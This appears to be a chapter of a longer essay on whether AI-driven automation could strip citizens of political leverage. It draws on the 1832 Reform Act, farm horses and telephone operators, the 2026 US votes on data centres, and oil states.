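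Their other methods give larger effects. When they matched constituencies that had several riots nearby with similar ones that had at most one, the riots explained about three-quarters of the increase. Another method uses the riots' spread along the roads from Kent and gives an effect large enough to explain the whole increase. That estimate is the least secure, since places near Kent may have differed in other ways. But the riots had no clear relation to the results of the 1830 election, held before they peaked, so it is unlikely that they simply broke out in areas that already favoured reform.

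The riots seem to have influenced voters more than politicians. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) analyses MPs' votes on the bill in March 1831 and finds that they were influenced somewhat by violence in towns but not by violence in the countryside. Peaceful campaigning also influenced them, and some supported the bill because their counties stood to gain seats.

The Reform Act became law in June 1832, after the House of Lords had rejected an earlier bill and more riots had broken out. It roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population. Farm labourers, who had rioted, did not gain the vote.

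### Why an elite would share power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) offers a theory of why rulers would give power to people who want to tax them. In its model, the poor can revolt and seize the country's wealth, but only in occasional periods when they are well organised or the government is weak. The rich can try to buy them off, but the poor know that the rich will stop paying once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes themselves in every later year.

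Suppose a revolution would make each poor family £5 a year better off, and taxes on the rich could provide at most £10 a year. If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the rich will pay £10 now but only about £1 a year on average after that. The poor would do better to revolt, so the rich have to offer them the vote. If a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the poor can expect about £9 a year without voting, so the rich can keep power. The threat of revolt therefore produces democracy when it is rare and welfare payments when it is constant. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state before it became a democracy.

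There is good evidence that fear played a part in the 1832 reform. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." But the model fits 1832 poorly in one respect. In the model, extending the vote is a binding promise to the poor only if they become the majority of voters, and in 1832 they got no votes at all. The reform looks more like a bargain with the middle class. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have hoped a limited reform would separate the poor from radical leaders, who made them more dangerous.

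The theory fits the next reform better. Riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866 preceded an act that increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, as the theory predicts, though the First World War must explain part of the increase. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report the same pattern of reform under threat in other European countries and in Africa in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

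Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations, such as changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class, and accept that all probably contributed. The Whigs, for example, had favoured limited reform long before the riots and expected the new voters to support them. A threat of revolt may therefore work best when part of the elite already has reasons of its own to make concessions.

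### The conditions that AI could remove

The rulers of 1830 could hang some rioters and transport others to Australia, but they still needed labourers to bring in the next harvest. If machines had done all the farm work, landowners would have lost nothing when labourers stopped working, although they would still have had to protect their barns from attack.

They also needed soldiers. The local militia couldn't cope with the Swing riots, so the government had to send regular troops, most of whom came from poor families. The government had reason to wonder whether these troops would keep obeying if the unrest spread to the cities. In Paris that July, some regiments had joined the crowd, and the French king lost his throne within days.

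Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end the state's dependence on soldiers, police and officials by doing their work. An armed drone would fire on a crowd without the reluctance soldiers can feel about shooting their neighbours. AI could also make it much easier to identify people who organise against the state. The authorities identified the writers of only a few Swing letters, but someone sending such letters today would have to evade cameras, phone records and software that recognises writing styles.

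People could still do a great deal of damage. Data centres and power lines are expensive and, as haystacks were, hard to guard completely, and a state that relied on AI would suffer if people destroyed them. But this leverage depends on how well machines can protect property, and it gives the state a reason to invest in better protection as well as to make concessions.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich pay no taxes in years when a revolt would be hopeless, unless the poor already have the vote. Most people in democracies now have it, and they can vote against automation without having to riot first. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away again, arguing that it is hard to exclude people from politics once they have voting rights and parties of their own. Much of that difficulty comes from the resistance people could put up, so excluding them would become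 easier if the state no longer needed their work, obedience or taxes.

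## Farm horses and telephone operators in the United States

British landowners in 1830 still needed labourers for the harvest, but a century later American farmers were ceasing to need horses, and the number of horses and mules on farms eventually fell by almost 90%. During the same decades, American telephone companies replaced most of their local operators with machines, yet later generations of young women seem to have been about as likely to have jobs as earlier ones. Comparing the two cases helps explain when displaced workers find new work.

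### The tractor

The number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, according to Equitable Growth's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number on farms alone peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's figures with those from a government study, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

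| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

Early tractors could plough, but they couldn't work between rows of growing crops until a new design appeared in 1924. Rubber tyres later let them haul loads, and a rotating shaft let them power the machines they towed. Until tractors could do all of this, farmers needed horses or mules as well. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept these animals. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

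A horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, whether or not it worked, and someone had to look after it. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving 940 million hours of fieldwork a year and another 760 million hours of caring for animals. In a 1943 study of Southern farms, using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs. But tractors were expensive to buy, so larger farms tended to adopt them first.

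### Why cheaper horses did not stop the decline

As tractors spread, horses became cheaper. After adjusting for inflation, a mature horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Feed also became cheaper, because tractors raised farm output and freed land that had fed horses. Researchers who compared the costs of farming with horses and with tractors have therefore often found little difference.

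An example with imaginary numbers shows why this didn't save the horse. Suppose a tractor can do one horse's work for $90 a year, and feeding and looking after the horse costs $80. The horse saves its owner $10 a year, so if it can work for ten years, a farmer will pay at most $100 for it. If raising a colt costs $150, farmers will keep the horses they have, but breeders will stop raising more. If the cost of the tractor then falls to $75 a year, even a farmer who got a horse for free would spend $5 a year more by using it instead of the tractor.

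Olmstead and Rhode find that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio of a horse's price to the cost of raising one reduced the number of colts relative to adult animals by about 7% to 9%. In six important breeding states, the number of registered breeding males typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1915. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15% to 30% of the new pulling power that farmers acquired each year, although they still did much of the work.

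Low horse prices delayed the tractor in some places. In one group of Southern states, only 1.3% of farms had tractors in 1925, yet horse prices had already halved across the country since 1920 because Northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South. The same feedback kept Britain's handloom weavers in business for a time, but in both cases it only delayed the replacement.

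### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) used horses and tractors to criticise the way economists measure productivity. Leontief made the full comparison between people and horses in a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints.

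Leontief argued that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced muscle power but still needed people to guide them, so demand for people's mental abilities grew and wages rose. Computers replace mental work too, so in principle a machine could replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Like the horse, this worker has no guarantee of finding another job. Lower wages could postpone the replacement, as smaller rations of oats could have postponed the tractor, but wages and rations can fall only so far, while engineers can keep improving machines.

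Leontief thought machines could not replace creative imagination, but he expected only a few outstanding people to earn much from it.

Leontief's forecast has done badly so far. American unemployment topped 10% in 1982 but has generally stayed far below that level since, and median real wages haven't fallen as he feared, as *Learning more from horse employment history* points out. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) objects that he wrote very little about how technology creates new industries and jobs, a serious omission because new work kept people employed. But this record offers limited reassurance, because horses also stayed employed until about 1918.

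Leontief also used the example of a telephone exchange that handles the same number of calls every year while machines gradually replace its 1,500 operators. Calls per operator keep rising, and labour productivity becomes infinite when the last operator leaves. So productivity can look best just as people stop mattering to production. American telephone companies had in fact replaced operators with machines, and this turned out much better for young women than the comparison with horses would suggest.

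### The switch to dial telephones

Operators connected early telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Most operators worked for AT&T, the country's largest employer. Because up to 40% of operators left each year, perhaps one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 did the job at some point.

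AT&T automated mainly because its network was growing, not because of local wages. Ten subscribers have 45 possible connections between them, but a hundred have 4,950, so large manual exchanges became slow and expensive. Dial telephones and mechanical switches let callers make local connections themselves. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how the change still took nearly a century after the technology was invented. The delay had little to do with operators losing their jobs.

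Each exchange switched over in a few minutes, which makes the effect unusually easy to study. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) combines the dates, taken from company archives and local newspapers, with census records from 1910 to 1940. It compares 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that didn't, allowing for differences in population. Similar cities often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, didn't until 1939.

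After a switch, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%. To find out what happened to the women who lost their jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next. Many of the women had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had put online. They compared over 27,000 operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

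Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were eight percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 at the start were about seven points less likely to be working at all. Women who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had. Losing the job therefore did lasting harm, especially to older women who had made a career of it.

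### The next generation

Younger women, who reached working age after the switch, did much better. About 40% of women aged 16 to 25 had jobs, and the switch changed this by only 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.8 points, slightly more than the 0.7% of young women whose operator jobs had disappeared. The employment figure alone is therefore not quite precise enough to show that other work replaced any of those jobs.

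Growth in other occupations makes this unlikely. For every 15 operator jobs that disappeared, restaurants provided about eight more jobs for young women, typing and secretarial work about five, and beauty parlours about one. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, who earned about as much as operators. Teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

Office work grew more in the cities that had switched than in those that had not, so its growth throughout the country can't explain the difference. Most of the additional secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. For instance, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as the reinstatement that Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts. They also found that telephone rates usually rose after a switch, so cheaper service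 does not seem to explain the new jobs. Young white women also did not take a larger share of these occupations from other groups.

This is much better evidence that displacement can create new work than the counts of new American jobs since 2023, because it compares cities with and without the displacement. How the new jobs arose is less certain. In the model, labour has to become cheaper before new jobs appear. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, but their data can't rule out a fall of 10%. Employers may also have wanted more typists all along but been unable to compete with the telephone company for workers.

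The new jobs didn't appear everywhere. The switch did reduce young women's employment where the Great Depression was most severe. Cities that depended on manufacturing also did worse, probably because most factory jobs went to men. So if AI caused a slump, it might also weaken the process that creates new work for the people it displaces.

### Why the outcomes differed

The mechanical switch took over one task, and operators could do many others. Telephone companies wanted applicants with a high school education, clear handwriting, quick arithmetic and a pleasant manner, all of which were useful in an office. Farmers kept horses mainly to pull things, and within a few decades engines could pull almost everything. The number of horses off farms, in cities and mines, fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, so there was little work in town for surplus farm horses. An AI system that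 took over most office tasks at once would be more like the engine than the switch.

The tractor displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it was doing the work of 1.7 million farm workers, which accounts for over a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. But many of the displaced workers, unlike the horses, could take jobs in other industries, and Csorba thought such jobs had sped up the merging of small farms.

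Horses could move too, as dealers could ship them across the country, but only to places where farmers had not yet bought tractors. Horses couldn't retrain, whereas young women could learn to type before looking for their first job, which was much easier than starting again at 35.

In both cases, most of the adjustment came from reducing the number of newcomers. Telephone companies could hire fewer young women, and breeders could produce fewer colts. Many farmers kept their old animals, and in 1940 only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. By 1956 the share was 49%, mostly for dog and cat food. Breeders don't raise animals that nobody will buy, but people have children without asking whether employers will need them. Those children must then earn enough to live on or get an income some other way.

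Secretaries and waitresses could earn enough to live on. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some light work, such as planting small fields, but that work was seldom worth the cost of their feed.

### Property, votes and purchases

Horses don't buy things as people do, but feeding them created much of the demand for crops. Their feed took 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, compared with 5 million in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode think the freed land almost certainly lowered crop and livestock prices and added to farmers' troubles between the wars. Like a firm in the *AI Layoff Trap* model, a farmer who replaced horses with a tractor bore hardly any of the resulting loss in demand, which was spread across everyone who sold crops. Farmers kept buying tractors despite the lost demand, but it increased the pressure on the government to help them.

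Unlike horses, farmers could vote for that help. Leontief joked that if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, things would have turned out very differently, and Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture, perhaps by calling it national defence and charging it to the military budget.

For people, Leontief proposed shorter hours, longer holidays and earlier retirement, so that everyone could share the remaining work. He warned against raising hourly pay to make up for the shorter hours, because more expensive labour would encourage employers to automate faster. The lost income would have to come from outside the market, as social security and unemployment insurance already do. This would require strengthening existing institutions and creating new ones, which he didn't expect to be easy.

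Owning shares in the machines could also protect people, but most would need to acquire shares first. Ownership and votes protect people only while courts and governments respect both.

The number of horses later partly recovered. The United States had 5.3 million in 1999, almost all for recreation, and farms had more horses that year than in 1960. People had become rich enough to keep horses they didn't need, and the number of horses now depended on what owners enjoyed and could afford.

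## The vote against data centres in the 2026 American elections

Unlike Leontief's horses, people can vote, and in November 2026 many Americans voted to limit AI data centres. Local ballots in ten states included 41 contests about data centres, and supporters of limits won 40, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day, and pro-AI political groups achieved little with the money they spent. Yet in one post-election poll, AI came last among the reasons people gave for their votes, at 1%.

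The results are the clearest sign so far that a political backlash might slow AI. But most of the anger was not about lost jobs, and limits on data centres may protect few workers.

### What voters decided

Voters approved 27 measures against data centres. Five were full bans, twelve were partial bans (some only on large data centres), and three were six-month moratoriums in Maine. Voters also defeated 13 measures that favoured development, including four that would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of these 40 results were non-binding statements of opinion. The only result in favour of development was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain projects, including data centres.

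A small number of people can force such a vote. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures per measure were enough to put up to $55 billion of data centre bonds on the December ballot (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

The morning after the election, Democrats led the Senate by 54 seats to 44, with two undecided, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where companies are building many such centres, PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

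Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $250 million on behalf of cryptocurrency and AI companies. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, according to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). But about $170 million of the total came from the crypto industry, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), so the defeat was mostly crypto's, and the effect of the AI industry's money is harder to judge.

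In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Their largest spending in those races supported the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". They spent far more, $21.3 million, on a single Democratic primary in New York, some of it for and some against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost, so the industry's opponents didn't win everywhere.

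### How AI can be unpopular and still come last

The polls seem to contradict each other until one looks at the questions:

| What pollsters asked | Answer |
|---|---|
| What drove your vote? | AI: 1%, the lowest of the options |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? | AI data centres: 3% |
| Were data centres a major factor in your vote? | Yes: 56% |
| Would you oppose a data centre in your community? | Yes: 65% |

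The first result is from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder described it at an event that Mills (2026) covers in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The second is from an October NBC poll, reported in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The third is from exit polls that Mathis (2026) cites in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*. The last is from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

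Imagine a voter who cares most about food prices, then health care, then a proposed data centre that might raise her electricity bill. She would honestly answer "prices" if a pollster asked for her main reason, and "yes" if the pollster asked whether data centres were a major factor. On a local measure about data centres, where food prices aren't at issue, she would vote against the data centre just as sincerely.

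An issue can matter to voters without helping them choose between candidates. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Where both candidates oppose data centres, a voter who feels strongly about them has to decide on some other basis. Reason magazine suggests this is why Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. A simpler explanation is that the advertisements didn't work.

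Data centres therefore probably made a small difference to who won Congress. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory anyway. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of AI. This is weak evidence that those records lost them their seats, because Republicans in Congress lean towards data centres on average and the article does not compare the losers with Republicans who kept similar seats.

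The local results are stronger evidence of what people think of data centres. They come from places where a project or campaign had already caused a dispute, so they can't represent the whole country, but national surveys also find opposition. In a Gallup poll in March, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while only 53% opposed a nuclear plant (Gioino, 2026, *Voters want relief from rising power bills*).

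### Electricity, water, noise and work

According to Reason, voters' main worry about data centres is higher electricity prices. Gioino cites an analysis that found wholesale prices near some data centres had risen by as much as 267% in five years. Gioino also cites an estimate by Cornell researchers that operators pay only about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. Other customers pay much of the rest through their bills.

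When people in the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, including water, and 15% mentioned their quality of life. Noise is a common complaint, and one resident compared it to "a plane in the sky that never lands" (Garekar, 2026, *A tech issue driving voter anger in US battleground states*). Data centres also take up a lot of land, often with little notice to neighbours.

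Some people complain that data centres employ few locals despite their size, and others fear that the AI inside will take their jobs. People in Cygnal's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who worried about training for careers that AI might eliminate. In Pennsylvania, Garekar connects the anger to the factories that closed in the 1980s and 1990s, when unemployment in some areas reached almost 20%.

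Voters also distrust the companies themselves. The law professor Nathaniel Persily traces this distrust to social media, and thinks AI executives made it worse by warning publicly about job losses. Some focus-group participants suspected data centres would be used for surveillance. Mamo heard voters complain more about a world that seemed "less and less in their control" than about any one thing AI had done.

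So only part of this anger would help slow disempowerment. A family whose electricity bill rises has reason to object even if nobody has lost a job. This objection grows as companies build more data centres, so it works against the growth of AI, but a company can remove it by paying for its own power. Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat in Ohio, promised to make data centres pay the full cost of their electricity. That would satisfy many voters, but it wouldn't protect office workers from being replaced by AI.

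Construction unions see data centres as a source of jobs, so they are an early example of the people Jedlička expected to defend AI because they have a stake in it.

### Whether fewer buildings means fewer layoffs

A town that bans data centres keeps out the noise, but its residents' jobs are as exposed to AI as before. An insurance company in Ohio, for example, can replace its claims staff with AI that runs in Virginia. Gioino expects many blocked projects to move to more welcoming places, and Mathis cites a similar prediction that large AI companies could turn to states with fewer restrictions.

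A town voting on a data centre faces a version of the problem in the *AI Layoff Trap* model. Refusing means giving up all the tax revenue and construction work the project would have brought, but if the refusal slows automation slightly, the benefit is spread over every worker in the country. It therefore makes sense for towns to vote based on local matters such as bills and water, and a local ballot is a poor way to protect jobs.

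If the bans prevented some construction altogether and kept a quarter of new chips out of use, the remaining additions would run just under four months behind schedule at the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates. If restrictions made AI 20% more expensive to run, a 13-fold annual fall in cost, the rate on Epoch AI's tests, would offset the increase in less than a month.

Restrictions that slowed growth year after year would have a much larger effect. Capacity that doubles every nine months grows 256-fold in six years, but only 16-fold if it doubles every eighteen months. Voters could in principle prolong the scarcity of compute that holds back automation in Restrepo's model. Companies would still use the compute they had where it was most profitable, which might well be in replacing expensive staff.

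Wider restrictions are harder to avoid, and some states have imposed them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, froze permits for new very large data centres for up to a year. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, halted new connections to the electricity grid until an audit was complete. Unless extended, these pauses only delay new capacity. After the election, the Republican senator Josh Hawley backed a nationwide moratorium. President Trump, who supports data centres, could veto one, and the Democrats have far fewer seats than the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a veto. Even under a national moratorium, companies could still build abroad.

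### Laws about displacement itself

A few laws directly address AI replacing workers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the most ambitious package on 30 September 2026. Employers there may no longer rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, and they must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, according to the governor's statement, which Newsroom America reprinted as *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

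The dismissal rule governs how an employer decides, so a human manager can still decide to replace ten clerks with software. The disclosure rule adds a line to a notice that employers already had to send 60 days before a mass layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that the law leaves the notice period, penalties and size thresholds unchanged. In California, a mass layoff generally means at least 50 people within 30 days. A firm that hires no graduates for three years doesn't have to send a notice for that, and most displacement since 2023 seems to have happened this way.

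Disclosure might still be useful as evidence. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These figures depend on what companies choose to announce. Three states now require companies to disclose AI's role, but Mamo points out that it is hard to establish whether automation caused a layoff.

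A less prominent part of the California package goes further by barring lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. This creates a weak link by law, because humans must still do that work however good AI becomes. Like the licensing rules that protect other professionals, the ban slows displacement and preserves leverage for as long as it lasts. Lawyers are unusually well placed to get such a rule. Call-centre workers, for example, have no licensing body, and their employer can move the work to another state.

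Chinese labour law offers another kind of protection. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. The company argued that circumstances had changed so much that it could no longer honour his contract. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal illegal because adopting AI had been the company's own choice. Rulings like this make it more expensive to replace existing staff, which should slow automation somewhat. They also give employers a reason not to hire people they may later be unable to dismiss.

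A tax on automation, the remedy that worked best in the *AI Layoff Trap* model, has attracted much more discussion than legislation. The European Parliament rejected a call for a robot tax in 2017. South Korea came closer a year later, but only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. In the United States, the bipartisan bills that Gioino lists after the midterms would fund computing for researchers, protect whistleblowers and let people sue over harmful AI products. None would make it more expensive to replace a worker. Asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, Mamo said there was no "robust policy response" yet.

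### How people vote when robots take their work

The spread of industrial robots was an earlier test of whether people who lose from automation vote against it. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021).

They couldn't rely on people's current jobs, because someone who lost a car factory job to a robot may now drive a taxi. Instead, they estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, based on the work similar people did then. They combined these probabilities with a score for how easily machines could do each job and with the pace at which the country was installing robots.

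A man who would have had an even chance of being a machine operator (score 0.8) or a shop assistant (score 0.2) has an average score of 0.5. If his country installs two robots per 1,000 workers, his exposure is 0.5 × 2 = 1. A woman in the same country who would almost certainly have been a shop assistant has an exposure of about 0.4. Comparing such people separates winners from losers within a region, whereas regional averages would mix them.

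More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after Anelli and his colleagues allowed for other explanations, such as hostility to immigrants and exposure to globalisation. An earlier version of the study, *We Were the Robots* (2019), covered 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. It found that exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics.

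The parties that gained these votes campaigned mostly on immigration and national sovereignty, and they didn't promise to remove the robots. American studies point in a similar direction. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found more support for Donald Trump in 2016 in areas with more robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not increased in the preceding years. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so many things could have changed the result. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), Nicole Wu found in a 2016 national survey that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and want less immigration.

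However, people sometimes blame the right thing. In a survey of Spanish workers for *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Aina Gallego and colleagues (2022) found that most thought new technology at work was good. Those who feared losing their jobs to it wanted little more compensation from the state than others did, but they did favour slowing technological change. This suggests that some voters would support measures that actually slow it if a party proposed them.

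Most voters never saw the industrial robots inside factories, but data centres are large, noisy and close to people's homes, and the companies that own them are famous. Angry voters in 2026 therefore blamed the AI industry much more directly than voters angry about robots had blamed robot makers. Their anger may still be misdirected if they focus on the buildings instead of the layoffs, as earlier voters focused on immigrants instead of robots.

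### Why the anger may not become law

Governments need economic growth, and AI investment has provided a lot of it. A party that suddenly stopped that investment could cause a recession and lose the next election. The new Democratic governors also have to run states that contain many of the data centres. Mamo, who is on their side, doesn't want to ban construction, because some parts of the country need the investment.

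Competition between countries works the same way as competition between towns, with more at stake. Democratic and Republican administrations have both argued that AI is central to competing with China. If each government expects the other to carry on, both have a reason to do the same, even if both would prefer a slower pace. A law that makes it more expensive to replace workers would also put a country's exporters at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that face no such law.

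Industry money may matter more between elections than during them. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, still had $34 million in late October, according to Sledge's analysis, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network supports candidates from both parties. Even a politician who would probably win may prefer to avoid a primary like the one Bores lost. Companies also lobby over the details of laws, which get much less attention than a proposed data centre beside a school.

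Laws also take time. White-collar employment in the United States started falling in April 2023, and California's notice law came almost three and a half years later. Until January 2029, Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. If compute keeps growing at its current rate, the capacity to replace workers could increase several-fold before a new president signs a bill. Moratoriums also leave existing data centres running, and those might already be enough to automate a good deal of office work.

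### Why it could still be strong

Politicians changed course quickly, though. According to Reason, data centres were barely an issue in 2025. In June 2025, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, was promoting a $20 billion Amazon project. By August 2026, before anyone had voted, he had announced binding standards on electricity costs, water use and transparency, and his Republican opponent was promising a moratorium. A wave of layoffs might provoke a much stronger response than 14 months of pressure over bills and noise did.

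General worry about AI has hardly changed since 2023. Garekar cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in 2023. In between, data centres gave people something specific to vote against. This suggests that much discontent had existed for years without much political effect, and that other concrete targets, such as a big local employer that replaces its staff with AI, could mobilise it again.

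The opposition is also bipartisan. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data centre, and Persily sees little difference between the parties in the places that voted for restrictions. An industry will find bipartisan opposition much harder to defeat by backing one party. White argues that the crypto industry's influence in Congress depended on politicians fearing its money, and that its losses have weakened that fear. The same may be true of AI companies.

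The timing could also help, because the data centre votes came while people still had leverage. Most Americans had jobs, paid taxes and could strike, and AI companies still needed new sites and grid connections from local officials. Voters can withhold sites and connections even if they have no job, as long as the officials answer to them.

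## States that do not depend on their citizens' work

Officials who answer to voters have so far also needed those voters to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. No government has yet been able to do without all three. Some have come close to doing without taxes because oil brings in a great deal of money and employs few people. These oil states are the best available test of whether people keep political leverage once a government doesn't need their work. The richest of them give their citizens plenty of money but little power. There is fairly strong evidence that oil has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980, but little sign that it brings down rich, established democracies.

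### How oil could weaken citizens

Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including a normal return for investors, and sells for $70. The other $60 is rent, which is income beyond what it takes to get the oil produced. A government that gets most of its revenue from rent is a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) cites a stricter definition, in which foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help to generate it.

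Oil money could protect a ruler in several ways. It can replace taxes, and people who aren't taxed have less reason to ask how the government spends its money. In early modern England and France, by contrast, kings who wanted more tax had to deal with demands for representation. Oil money can also pay for public jobs and favours that keep people content, and for police and soldiers to suppress unrest.

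The argument about taxes is the most disputed. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy. But Ross also describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that supports the argument. A treatment that focused on taxation led villagers to monitor officials more, while one that focused on windfall revenue did not.

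### What Ross found, and the case against it

In the 2001 study, Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A country as dependent on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and earns the state little rent.

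Ross also tested the tax mechanism. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Taxes therefore seem to explain part of the effect but not most of it.

Countries with oil may differ from others in unmeasured ways, and one remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross did this in a footnote to his 2001 study, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this the centre of their criticism in 2011. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found that countries did not become less democratic after their oil income rose.

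This objection is serious, but it addresses a slightly different claim. Saudi Arabia could hardly have become less democratic when it grew rich. If oil mattered there, it prevented a change that might otherwise have come decades later, and a study of what follows each rise in income can easily miss that. Later work cited in Ross's 2015 review separates the two effects and finds that a high level of oil income hinders democracy, while short-term rises make no consistent difference.

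*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014), a reanalysis of Haber and Menaldo's data, concludes that the critics may be right about the years before the 1970s but not about those since. Between 1960 and 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross's explanation is that most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, so rulers began to receive money that foreign companies used to keep.

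If that is right, oil began to protect dictators only when the money went to the government. Oil fields employed few people before the 1970s too, and this alone didn't protect dictators. A state whose citizens lose their jobs to AI might therefore still have to bargain for revenue, but perhaps with AI companies instead of workers.

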